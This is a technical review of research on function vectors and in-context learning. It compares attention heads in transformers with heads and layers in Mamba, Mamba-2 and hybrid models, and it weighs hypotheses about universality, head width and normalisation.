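According to the universality hypothesis, different models learn the same internal mechanisms. If a strong version were true, researchers could work out how in-context learning happens in a small model and expect the same explanation to hold in a large one. Olsson and colleagues relied partly on this reasoning when they argued that a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation for why many behaviours related to induction heads change smoothly from small models to large ones.

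Yin and Steinhardt argue that their results count against strong versions of universality. Induction heads and function vector heads both contribute to few-shot learning in small models, but above 1 billion parameters, induction heads without high function vector scores contribute very little. Someone who studied only a very small model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a large one.

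The results also fit a weaker version of the claim, that small and large models have similar components and differ mainly in how much each contributes. In models of all sizes, function vector heads tend to be slightly deeper than induction heads, and the two kinds appear in the same order during training. Function vector heads matter more than induction heads in nearly all the models. Pythia 70M is the clearest exception, but it may be too small to have developed function vector heads.

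Han and colleagues found that the tasks with the clearest representations in Llama 3.1 8B, such as finding nouns and pronouns, were also among the clearest in Llama 3.1 70B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They suggest that the models learned similar mechanisms because their training text was similar.

But the agreement may only mean that the same tasks are common in all the models' training data. Two models could both represent nouns clearly while using quite different heads. Han and colleagues' findings also don't directly conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, because Han and colleagues tested no transformer language model below 2 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence suggests that by that size, induction heads have already lost most of their separate role in few-shot learning.

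## Head width and other differences between transformer families

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in their 12 models and found that function vector heads do not tend to score higher in larger models, even though the ablations suggest that larger models rely more on these heads. The best heads in two mid-sized models, Pythia 1B and 1.4B, score markedly higher than those in the other ten. Scores are very low in both the smallest model, Pythia 70M, and the largest, Llama 2 7B.

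| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Head width | Function vector scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 64 | Very low |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 64 | In between |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 64 | In between |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 256 | High |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 128 | High |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 80 | In between |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 128 | In between |
| GPT-2 117M | 12 | 12 | 64 | In between |
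| GPT-2 345M | 24 | 16 | 64 | In between |
| GPT-2 774M | 36 | 20 | 64 | In between |
| GPT-2 1.6B | 48 | 25 | 64 | In between |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 32 | 128 | Very low |

Head width is the number of dimensions in a head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream. Induction scores are similar in all 12 models.

### How weak heads can add up to a strong vector

A model can have low head scores and still have a strong function vector, because the score measures what each head does alone. When the right answer is very unlikely, one head's small effect hardly changes its probability, but the effects of many heads together can make it the most likely answer.

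In an invented example, the right answer starts with log-odds of −4 on a shuffled prompt, a probability of 1.8%. In model A, 20 heads each add 0.3 to the log-odds. Restoring one raises the probability to 2.4%, so each head scores only 0.006, but restoring all 20 raises it to 88%. In model B, one head adds 3 and the others add nothing. Restoring that head raises the probability to 27%, the most B can reach, so the head scores 0.25, about 40 times as much as any head in A.

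Scores can also be low because a model already does well on shuffled prompts, which leaves less probability for any head to add. Llama 2 70B does better than GPT-J on these prompts without a vector, so this effect may lower the scores of larger models in particular.

It is unclear how widely real models spread a task over their heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that only a few heads in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 have a measurable effect, but testing heads one at a time could easily miss contributions as small as those in model A.

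Wang and colleagues added the average outputs of all the heads in a layer, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the layers where this helped most did not necessarily contain the highest-scoring heads. Heads with low scores therefore seem to carry some useful information about the task.

### The head-width conjecture

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models with wide heads for their size have stronger function vector heads. Heads are 256 dimensions wide in Pythia 1B and 128 in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size. This is plausible because a wider head can carry more information from the examples to the last token. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that narrow heads explain the weak injection results in Mamba-2.

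Injection provides a second piece of evidence. Yin and Steinhardt summed the outputs of the top 2% of heads in each model and added the result a third of the way up the model as it processed shuffled prompts. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy that good examples give across 40 tasks. Pythia 2.8B's heads are 80 dimensions wide, while Yin and Steinhardt report a width of 128 for other models of similar size. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

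The models in the table with 128-dimensional heads have 1.4, 6.9 and 7 billion parameters, so "similar size" is a loose description here. GPT-2 1.6B is about as close in size to Pythia 2.8B as Pythia 1.4B is, and its function vector works even though its heads have only 64 dimensions. This is the clearest evidence against head width as the explanation for the failure in Pythia 2.8B.

Neither absolute head width nor head width divided by parameter count explains the scores. Llama 2 7B scores lower than Pythia 6.9B, although both have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions per head. Pythia 70M has by far the highest ratio of head width to parameter count, but it doesn't have the strongest heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small to form function vector heads and that Llama 2's design may lower its scores. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they leave the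 conjecture supported mainly by two models from one family.

Todd and colleagues' results in larger models are also evidence against an effect of head width. GPT-J's heads are 256 dimensions wide and GPT-NeoX's are 96, but their function vectors recover almost the same share of few-shot accuracy on prompts without examples.

Two pairs of Pythia models seem to give more support to the idea that wider heads help. Pythia 410M and 1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, and 1.4B has wider heads and higher scores. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B also match in layers and heads, and the vector works only in 6.9B, which has wider heads. But in each pair, the model with wider heads also has a wider residual stream and at least twice as many parameters.

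### What head width can and cannot limit

Narrow heads limit what one head can write, but they don't necessarily limit the sum. Let a model have $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and heads of width $w$. In all 12 models, the residual stream has width $d = Hw$. The top 2% of heads number $0.02LH$, and each can write in at most $w$ independent directions, so the share of the stream's dimensions that they can reach together is at most

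$$\frac{0.02\,LH \times w}{d} = 0.02\,L$$

The width cancels out, so the limit is 64% in both Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B because both have 32 layers. The smaller model's vector therefore fails for some reason other than its heads jointly having too few dimensions available.

Head width has a more direct effect on the score of a single head. Each head produces an eighth of a layer's attention output in Pythia 1B and a thirty-second in Pythia 2.8B. Replacing a larger part of the output will usually change the model's answer more, even if both models represent the task equally well. One could check this without training any new models, by replacing four heads at a time in Pythia 2.8B and comparing the effect with that of replacing one head in Pythia 1B.

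The function vector may have failed in Pythia 2.8B because of how Yin and Steinhardt built or injected it. Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors worked about as well in this model as in Pythia 6.9B, so the state at the last token does contain the task, and later layers can act on it. But Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer, whereas Yin and Steinhardt injected the function vector at the same relative depth in every model. That depth may be a bad choice for Pythia 2.8B, the vector may be too weak, or much of the task information may come from heads outside the top 2%. The obvious next step is to test more layers, strengths and numbers of heads.

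To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to train models that differ only in how they divide attention into heads. With a residual stream 2,048 dimensions wide, each layer could have 8 heads of width 256, 16 of width 128 or 32 of width 64. All three versions would have the same number of parameters, because the attention matrices stay the same size. Researchers would need to train each version on the same text, from several random starting points, and continue well past the stage at which function vector heads appear.

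The comparison should cover single heads, groups of heads with the same combined width, and summed vectors injected at the best layer and strength for each model. If wider heads produce better summed vectors, the conjecture is probably right. If only the scores of single heads change, width mainly affects the measurement.

These three versions would still not separate the effect of wide heads from the effect of few heads. A further set could keep 16 heads per layer and vary their width, resizing the perceptron to keep the parameter count equal.

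### Gemma 3

Function vectors fail more completely in Gemma 3. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tested them on prompts without examples in three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, using the best layer it found for each task. They worked in all three Qwen3 models but in none of the Gemma 3 models. The number of heads summed is unlikely to be the reason, since it was 16 in the 4-billion-parameter model of each family. Task vectors worked in both families, so Gemma 3 can perform a task from an injected state.

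The paper suspects two causes, normalisation and a growing residual stream, and both could weaken an added vector. Before attention or the perceptron reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on its length relative to the state already there. Adding a vector at right angles to the state turns the state by about 27 degrees if the vector is half as long as the state, but by only about 0.6 degrees if it is a hundredth as long. A task vector avoids this problem because it replaces the whole state and so already has the right length.

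Gemma 3 also normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, a step that Qwen3 lacks. If researchers sum the heads' outputs from before this step, the result may have the wrong length, and it may also have the wrong direction because the step rescales each dimension by a different amount. They could test for this by applying the same rescaling to each head's output before summing.

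Nadaf's vectors have an average length of 277 to 283 in the earlier Gemma 2, compared with 16 to 21 in Llama 3.1 and 10 to 13 in Mistral. A strength that suits Llama could therefore be far too weak for Gemma. This evidence is indirect because his vectors are differences between whole states, not sums of head outputs. Within Gemma 2, longer vectors transfer no better between prompt templates (the correlations are −0.03 and −0.05).

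Scale and normalisation can also matter in other kinds of steering. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that a vector of fixed length can be a large change in one model and a negligible one in another, so it scales each vector to the model's own activations at the vector's layer.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that trained vectors worked less well at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B than at neighbouring layers. To locate the cause, the paper tested vectors trained at several points between the perceptrons of layers 24 and 25. Adding a vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 removed most of the shortfall, so the normalisation was limiting the vectors' effect.

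A similar test in Gemma 3 would be informative, and so would multiplying the function vectors by larger factors. Scoring individual heads would also help, because the scores don't depend on finding the right injection strength. High scores would mean that the heads carry the task and that the problem lies in how researchers combine or inject the heads' outputs.

### Other design features and newer families

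Most newer transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys, which are used to choose tokens, and the same values, which are read from those tokens. Function vectors work in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3, which all use grouped-query attention. Sharing keys and values therefore doesn't prevent function vectors from working, though it could affect how many heads are needed. None of these comparisons varies grouped-query attention alone.

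Sliding-window attention, which limits a head to recent tokens, probably doesn't explain the failure in Gemma 3, though it is a more obvious explanation because most of the model's layers use it. The window covers about a thousand tokens, far more than eight short examples take up, so the heads in those layers can still attend to every example.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, has little effect on the length of Nadaf's vectors in Gemma 2. Their average length is 283 in the base version and 277 in the tuned one. Tuning could still change how well the vectors work.

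Models with similar attention layers can also respond differently to the same method. Wang and colleagues injected head averages into Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which improved both models' accuracy on fact-recall and word-transformation tasks. The results were much less consistent on tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, and injection made Qwen2.5 worse on these tasks. They suspect that training data and procedures account for some of the differences between the two models. They left Gemma 3 1B out of these tests, so their results don't show whether the failure in Gemma 3 extends to its smallest models.

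The evidence for OLMo is less direct, because Han and colleagues measured task decodability in it and did not inject function vectors.

### Function vectors for images

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested two transformers that process images as well as text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Both combine an image encoder with a language model, and Fu and colleagues looked for function vector heads only in the language model.

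The task is to name the object in a certain spatial relation to another, such as the object above it. Each prompt contains four example images with answers, followed by a new image and the name of one object in it. For the corrupted prompts, Fu and colleagues chose the example answers so that each relation (above, below, left and right) appeared once, which leaves the intended relation unclear. For each relation, they then summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads to get a function vector. The vectors worked best with about 6 to 12 heads and got worse when more were added.

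They also trained each vector on images without examples, keeping the model itself fixed. For artificial images, this took 1,000 training images. They then tested the vectors on objects that had not appeared in training:

| Model | Four examples | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The extracted vectors do slightly better than examples, but examples do poorly. Each artificial image contains five objects besides the one in the question, so a model picking one of them at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL is barely above that with either examples or the extracted vector.

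The trained vector shows that Qwen3-VL can perform the task well from a single vector at one layer. The extracted vector therefore limited performance, not the later layers' ability to use one. The 72.2% result is not evidence that the heads contained the full relation, because the training images supplied new information about the right answers.

The same training barely helps OpenFlamingo, although the two models are similar in size. OpenFlamingo's vision component may not give the language component enough information about where objects are, or its later layers may be unable to use this kind of vector. Testing whether OpenFlamingo's internal states encode the objects' positions would help distinguish these explanations.

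## Function vectors in Mamba and Mamba-2

Mamba and Mamba-2 have no attention, but they can still learn a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether function vectors depend on attention or can form through any mechanism that carries information from the examples to the last token.

### How a state-space layer works

An attention head can look back at every earlier token. A state-space layer keeps only a state, a fixed set of numbers that it updates at each token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, write the update and the readout as

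$$h_t = \bar A\,h_{t-1} + \bar B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar A$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $\bar B$ sets how the new input enters the state, and $C$ sets what the layer reads out of the state. Inside the layer, each token is represented by several thousand numbers, called channels, and each channel has its own small state.

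Applying the update repeatedly from an empty state gives

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{ti}\,x_i, \qquad w_{ti} = C\,\bar A^{\,t-i}\,\bar B$$

So the output is a weighted sum over the tokens up to the current one, as in an attention head. But the weight $w_{ti}$ depends only on how far back token $i$ is, so the layer can't use a token's content to give an answer more weight than a comma.

Mamba removes this restriction by computing $\bar B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current token. The step size controls forgetting through $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is negative, so a large step erases most of the old state and a small one leaves it almost unchanged. In the simplest case, the update becomes

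$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. If the state is 4 and the input is 10, a gate of 0.9 moves the state to 9.4, while a gate of 0.01 moves it only to 4.06.

Gu and Dao tested Mamba's architecture on a task where the model has to copy certain tokens that appear at random positions among filler. It scored 56.4% with fixed parameters and 99.8% with parameters that depend on the input. They also showed that a model can learn induction without attention. They trained a two-layer Mamba model on the task that induction heads perform, using sequences of 256 tokens, and it still performed perfectly on sequences of a million tokens.

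The state update is one step in a larger block. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the Mamba-2 block as starting with a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. The block then updates the state, reads it out, multiplies the result by a term computed from the current token, and projects it back to the residual stream. Mamba works in much the same way. Neither model has a separate multilayer perceptron, and Gu and Dao use two blocks in place of each transformer layer, which contains both attention and a perceptron. Mamba 1.4B therefore has 48 layers, compared with 24 in Pythia 1.4B.

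### How Mamba-2 divides a layer into heads

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, grouped the channels into heads, usually 64 or 128 channels wide, mainly to speed up training. Each head in Mamba-2 forgets at a single rate, whereas *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) points out that the parts of Mamba's state decay independently. *StateX* (2025) writes head $h$ as

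$$S_{t,h} = \alpha_{t,h}\,S_{t-1,h} + \Delta_{t,h}\,k_t^{\top} v_{t,h}, \qquad o_{t,h} = q_t\,S_{t,h} + D_h\,v_{t,h}$$

The state $S$ is now a grid of numbers. The vector $v$ is the content to store, $k$ determines where in the grid it goes, and $q$ determines what the head reads. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole grid at each token, and the term with $D$ passes the current token straight through. Leaving that term aside, the head's output is a sum of the stored vectors $v_{i,h}$ with weights

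$$w_{ti,h} = (q_t \cdot k_i)\;\Delta_{i,h}\;\alpha_{i+1,h}\cdots\alpha_{t,h}$$

An attention head also compares a query with a key to decide how much weight a token gets. Dao and Gu prove that this kind of layer is equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax (the step that makes the weights sum to one) and with weights that shrink with distance.

Mamba-2's heads are less independent than attention heads, though. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) notes that in practice the heads share the weights that produce $k$ and $q$, so the match $q_t \cdot k_i$ is the same for every head in a layer. The heads can differ in what they store, how strongly they write each token and how quickly they forget, but they can't each match a different kind of token as attention heads can.

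They also affect one another's size. According to *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step just before the final projection, to keep the training of larger models stable. If $u_h$ is a head's output when it reaches this step, and $W_h$ is the part of the projection that applies to it, the layer adds to the residual stream

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_h W_h\,u_h$$

where $r$ is the typical size of all the heads' outputs together (and $W_h$ includes the step's learned scaling). This is still a sum over heads, but enlarging one head's output increases $r$ and so shrinks the contribution of every other head.

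### What to use in place of an attention head

In Mamba-2, a head's output is the obvious replacement for the output of an attention head. Mamba isn't divided into heads, so the units to choose from are either very large or very small.

The largest unit is the whole layer, and the smallest is a single channel. There are theoretical reasons to prefer the channel. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) proves that one channel can express every function that one attention head can, in a simplified setting where the inputs are single numbers and attention has no softmax. Dao and Gu likewise describe Mamba as having heads of width 1.

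Wang and colleagues scored whole Mamba layers, treating each layer as one head. Scoring each channel separately would take a very long time. Mamba 1.4B has 4,096 channels in each of its 48 layers, or 196,608 in total, so scoring every channel on 25 prompts for each of 17 tasks would require more than 80 million interventions. Scoring whole layers requires about 20,000.

### The tests on Mamba and Mamba-2

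Wang and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) compared Mamba 1.4B and Mamba-2 1.3B with three transformers and two hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The paper uses 17 tasks that a model can do from the query and what it already knows, such as naming a country's currency, translating a word or forming a plural. Most of these came from Todd and colleagues. Another 16 tasks involve judging a text, such as deciding whether a tweet is hateful, whether financial news is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. The paper calls these two types parametric knowledge retrieval and contextual knowledge understanding. They can be called "recall" and "passage reading" for short, although a few recall tasks, such as capitalising a word, need little stored knowledge.

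Before examining the models' internals, Wang and colleagues checked whether the models learn from examples. Earlier studies, such as *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024), had found that state-space models can. On the recall tasks, all the models learned from correct examples. On passage reading, examples helped Mamba and the transformers, but Mamba-2 did barely better than with no examples.

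However, Mamba-2's accuracy on passage reading fell sharply when every example had a wrong answer, so it does use the examples. Wang and colleagues also swapped the answers consistently, replacing "hate" with "non-hate" in both the examples and the expected answer. Mamba-2 learned these reversed tasks, and additional examples helped more than before.

They then scored the heads much as Todd and colleagues had, with ten examples per prompt and separate scores for recall and passage reading. They injected the averages head by head into prompts without examples. For ablation, they replaced the selected heads' outputs at the last token with their averages over all tasks of the same type. Both tests covered the top 2% to the top 20% of heads.

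On the recall tasks, injection improved accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mamba, but hardly changed it in Mamba-2. On both types of task, ablation lowered accuracy about as much in Mamba-2 as in the other models. The results appear as curves without listed values, so the sizes of these differences are approximate.

Wang and colleagues also added the averages for one whole layer at a time. In Mamba, doing this at the middle layers markedly affected recall. This version is closer to the original function vector method than adding averages at up to nine layers, because it adds one vector at one layer. It is also the study's best evidence that a single vector can convey a task to Mamba.

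### Why the two tests disagree in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 learns the recall tasks from examples, so a lack of ability can't explain why injection fails. If Wang and colleagues are right that its heads do something other than retrieve the task, a head might, for example, help the model process the query word. Ablation at the last token would disrupt that too.

However, Mamba-2's heads may contain information about the task that is useful only in combination with other information from the examples. In an ablation test, the examples are still in the prompt and the states have already stored their contents, because the intervention changes only what the selected heads write at the last token. In an injection test, the prompt contains no examples, so the averages must supply all the information that examples would otherwise provide.

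Injecting the same averages into prompts with shuffled answers would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-J's function vectors work much better on these prompts than on prompts without examples. If the injection improved Mamba-2's performance on shuffled prompts, its heads would have to carry some information about the task. If it didn't, the explanation from Wang and colleagues would be more likely.

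A more mundane possibility is that normalisation weakens the injection. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* places this step after the multiplication by a term from the current token, so anything added to a head's output before the multiplication passes through both. Suppose all the heads in a layer have outputs of similar size, and adding a head's average output roughly doubles its output. If this happens to 20% of the heads, $r$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{0.8 + 0.2 \times 4}$, or 1.26. The selected heads' contributions then grow by a factor of 1.58 instead of 2, and the others' shrink by about a fifth. If every output in the layer doubled, the normalisation would cancel the change completely.

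Mean ablation would be much less affected, because it replaces one output with another of roughly similar size. Normalisation could therefore weaken injection in Mamba-2 without much affecting ablation, which matches the results. But this would apply only if the averages are added before the normalisation step, and most of the effect survives in the example with 20% of the heads, so normalisation is probably at most part of the explanation. Trying larger multiples of the averages, or adding them after normalisation, would show how much it matters.

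### Whether Mamba-2's heads are too narrow

Wang and colleagues suspect that Mamba-2 differs from Mamba because its heads are too narrow, a hypothesis much like Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture about transformers.

Llama 3.2 1B is a counterexample to the simple version of this hypothesis. Its heads have 64 dimensions, like those of Mamba-2 1.3B, yet injection works in Llama. GPT-2's heads also have 64 dimensions, and Yin and Steinhardt found that its function vectors work too.

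| Model | What counts as a head | Number | Width | Top 2% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Attention head | 512 | 64 | 10 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention head | 336 | 128 | 6 | 67 |
| Mamba 1.4B | Whole layer | 48 | 4,096 | 0 | 9 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Head | 3,072 | 64 | 61 | 614 |

(The last two columns round down.)

The selected heads also aren't too narrow when taken together. The top 2% of Mamba-2's heads, 61 heads of 64 dimensions each, have 3,904 dimensions in total, nearly twice the width of the residual stream. The same share of Llama's heads has 640. Mamba-2 isn't short of memory either, since Dao and Gu say its design allows a state at least eight times as large as Mamba's.

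Whether Mamba fits the hypothesis also depends on how one counts its heads. Injection works in Mamba, which fits the hypothesis if each layer is one head, because Mamba then has by far the widest heads in the table. If each channel is a head, Mamba has the narrowest heads possible, and the result no longer fits. Researchers can therefore learn little about head width from comparing Mamba with Mamba-2 until they use the same unit for both.

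Single heads might also be a poor unit in Mamba-2 because the heads of a layer share their $k$ and $q$ vectors. In a transformer, one head can concentrate on the answers in the examples while others in its layer attend to other tokens. In Mamba-2, the heads of a layer share the same match between tokens, so useful information may be spread over many of them. This is speculative, but if it is right, the heads of whole layers should work better than the same number of heads selected individually. Mamba also shares its write and read vectors across the channels of a layer, which could explain why treating the layer as one unit works in Mamba.

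Selecting heads is also harder in Mamba-2 because, with 3,072 heads, more will score highly by chance. Wang and colleagues scored the heads on 25 prompts per task with a single random seed. Todd and colleagues also used 25 prompts per task, but ranked only 448 heads in GPT-J. If every true effect were zero and the errors were independent with the same normal distribution, the best of 3,072 heads would score about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, compared with about 2.2 for the best of 48 layers. Some of Mamba-2's 61 top heads may therefore have been selected because of noise. Scoring the heads again on new prompts would show how stable the ranking is.

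### What the results for Mamba depend on

Mamba 1.4B has 48 layers, and 2% of 48 is less than one, so the smallest setting selects no layers. The largest selects nine. Mamba's curve is therefore based on at most nine units, each of which produces everything its layer writes to the residual stream.

A Mamba layer also does work that perceptrons do in a transformer. Injecting averages into 20% of Llama's attention heads changes none of its perceptrons, while doing the same in Mamba changes nearly a fifth of all the layers' outputs. Success in Mamba is therefore more like success from adding averages of entire transformer layers, including their perceptrons, than success from adding averages of a few attention heads.

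Ablation has the same problem. Replacing a Mamba layer's output removes both the information it carries from the examples and whatever the layer was doing with the query. The loss of accuracy shows that the layer matters at the last token, but not that it matters because it carries information about the task.

The result still implies that Mamba has some representation of the task that the rest of the model can use. The averages come from prompts with many different queries, so they can't contain the answer to a new query, yet adding them improves accuracy on recall. A large part of what Todd and colleagues found in transformers was that a small set of components carries the representation, and the experiment doesn't show this for Mamba.

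This method also differs from the original in adding the averages separately at each layer, rather than adding their sum at one layer. Todd and colleagues found that the two approaches worked about equally well in GPT-J, but nobody seems to have compared them in Mamba. A simple test would be to sum the averages of Mamba's top nine layers and add the result about a third of the way up the model.

### Recall and passage reading

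The effect of injection depends on the task as well as the architecture. In the models where injection clearly improves recall, it helps much less with passage reading and sometimes lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that function vectors are not central to passage reading.

This makes sense if a function vector mainly specifies which operation to perform. "France" is enough to determine the answer when the task is to name a country's capital, but classifying a tweet as hateful or not is still difficult once the task is specified. The examples may also help the model determine which tweets count as hateful, and an average over many different texts could easily lose that information.

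GPT-J's sentiment vector provides some support for this account, since it contained the possible answers but did little to help the model choose between them. The scoring method used by Wang and colleagues compares only the possible answers with one another, so a vector that just makes them all more likely by the same amount does not improve the score.

Part of the gap may arise because the passage tasks leave less room for improvement. Several have only two possible answers, so random guessing gets about half right, whereas a translation task has hundreds. Mamba-2 also gains so little from correct examples on passage reading that even a perfect vector would have little to restore. Reporting recovery for each task would correct for both problems, though recovery would be very unstable for Mamba-2 on these tasks. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, since examples help Mamba and the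 transformers with passage reading.

The two types of task also mostly use different heads, except in Mamba, where the same layers tend to score highly on both. In the other models, the same few heads score highly across recall tasks, while scores on passage reading are more scattered.

Some of this separation could be noise. Passage prompts are longer and more varied than single words, and 25 of them may not give a stable ranking. Two rankings from different sets of passage prompts might also share few heads. Comparing rankings from two halves of the prompts would show how much overlap to expect when the type of task is the same.

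Mamba may be an exception only because the analysis treats each of its layers as a single head. If recall and passage reading used different channels in the same layer, the analysis would count them as using the same head. A transformer could look similar if researchers ranked whole layers, since its best heads for both types of task may be in the same few layers. Ranking Llama's layers this way would be easy and would show whether Mamba is really different.

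### Training data and other sizes

The same two researchers trained both the Mamba and Mamba-2 families on the Pile. Gu and Dao used 300 billion tokens for Mamba, and Dao and Gu report the same amount for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Differences in data are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two. Mamba-2 being a weaker model overall is also an unlikely explanation, since Dao and Gu report that their largest Mamba-2 model outperforms the largest Mamba.

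Comparisons with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 are much less controlled, because Meta and Alibaba trained those models on trillions of tokens from other sources.

Pythia 1.4B would be a better transformer for this purpose. According to Gu and Dao, it has the same tokenizer, training data and number of training tokens as Mamba 1.4B. Yin and Steinhardt found that it has some of the strongest function vector heads among their 12 models, which gives a clear effect to compare against. Mamba averages 59.7% on six standard tests without examples, against 55.2% for Pythia, so a weaker result in Mamba would not mean that it is a worse language model in general.

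No other group seems to have published function vector results for Mamba or Mamba-2 at any size. The claims that function vectors work in Mamba and fail in Mamba-2 therefore each rest on one model. In transformers, results from a single model can be misleading, as they would be if someone had tested only Pythia 2.8B.

Replication wouldn't require training new models. Gu and Dao released Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, close in size to Pythia models trained on the same data, and Dao and Gu released a similar range for Mamba-2. Using whole layers as the unit in all three families, and then groups of 64 channels in both Mamba and Mamba-2, would show whether the difference between Mamba and Mamba-2 remains when the units match and whether it changes with model size.

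## Hybrid models that mix attention and state-space layers

A hybrid model contains both attention and state-space layers, trained together on the same text. This avoids the difference in training data that complicates comparisons of Mamba with Llama or Qwen. If both kinds of layer could carry information about a task from the examples to the last token, researchers can use a hybrid to find out which kind learns to do so.

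Wang and colleagues ran their injection and ablation tests on two hybrids, Hymba 1.5B and Zamba2 1.2B, which combine the layers in different ways.

### Two designs

Each of Hymba's 32 layers has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head, which all read the same input side by side. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Hymba*, write a layer's output as

$$Y = W\big(\beta_1\,\mathrm{norm}(Y_{\text{attn}}) + \beta_2\,\mathrm{norm}(Y_{\text{ssm}})\big)$$

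Here $Y_{\text{attn}}$ is the output of the attention heads (the attention stream) and $Y_{\text{ssm}}$ is the output of the Mamba head (the Mamba stream). The layer normalises each stream, rescales it by learned factors $\beta$, averages the two and projects the result with the matrix $W$. Dong and colleagues added the normalisation because the Mamba outputs were consistently larger than the attention outputs.

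Zamba2 stacks its layers one after another, with 37 Mamba-2 layers of 64 heads each and six attention layers of 32 heads each. The six attention layers reuse a single attention block, with small adjustments to its weights each time (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024, *The Zamba2 Suite*).

Both hybrids learn from examples on the recall tasks, such as naming a capital or translating a word. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight:

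| Model | Recall, 0 → 16 examples | Passage reading, 0 → 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hymba 1.5B | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 |
| Zamba2 1.2B | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 |

With 16 examples, the hybrids do about as well on recall as the two models without attention. State-space layers can therefore learn these tasks on their own, so if a hybrid relies on attention for them, the reason isn't that its other layers can't learn them.

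Zamba2 gains almost nothing from examples on passage reading, much like Mamba-2. Zamba2 can still learn new associations from a prompt, since its score rises from 34.4 to 40.9 when Wang and colleagues consistently swap the answers.

### Injecting and ablating each stream

On the recall tasks, injecting average outputs into the attention heads clearly improved both hybrids, while injecting them into the state-space heads helped only slightly. But in Hymba, injecting into both streams worked better than injecting into attention alone, so the Mamba stream contributes something. Wang and colleagues also conclude from their ablations that attention heads matter most.

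Injecting into one layer at a time gave similar results. In Zamba2, the attention layers, especially those in the middle of the model, had a large effect on both types of task. In Hymba, most of the effect came from the attention stream.

On passage reading, injecting into the state-space stream lowered accuracy in both hybrids. In Zamba2, injecting into attention alone still helped, but the loss from the state-space stream was so large that injecting into both streams did worse than injecting into random low-scoring heads.

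Part of the reason may be that Zamba2 has so many Mamba-2 heads. The top 20% of its heads is more than 400 heads, but the model has only 192 attention heads, so most of the heads changed at that setting must be Mamba-2 heads.

Examples barely help Zamba2 with passage reading, which would explain why injection fails to help, but not why it does harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the state-space heads have other functions. For example, the heads' average outputs might mostly contain information about the passages in the example prompts, and adding them would then interfere with the model's reading of the new passage.

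### How surprising the result is

Attention heads make up 800 of Hymba's 832 heads, or 96%, so most of its highest-scoring heads would be attention heads even if the scores were random. The top 2% is 16 heads, and a random choice of 16 would include no Mamba heads about half the time.

In Zamba2, only 192 of 2,560 heads are attention heads, or 7.5%. A random top 2% would contain about four of them and nearly 50 Mamba-2 heads. Finding the function vector heads mainly in attention is therefore much stronger evidence in Zamba2 than in Hymba. (The overlaps between tasks that Wang and colleagues report fit a ranking of 2,240 heads rather than 2,560. Attention's share would then be 8.6%, which makes little difference.)

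But counting heads understates the evidence from Hymba, because its heads differ so much in size. A single Mamba head produces one of the two streams, while 25 attention heads share the other. If the streams carried equal amounts of task information, replacing the Mamba head should have a much larger effect than replacing a typical attention head, and the Mamba heads would rank near the top despite being few.

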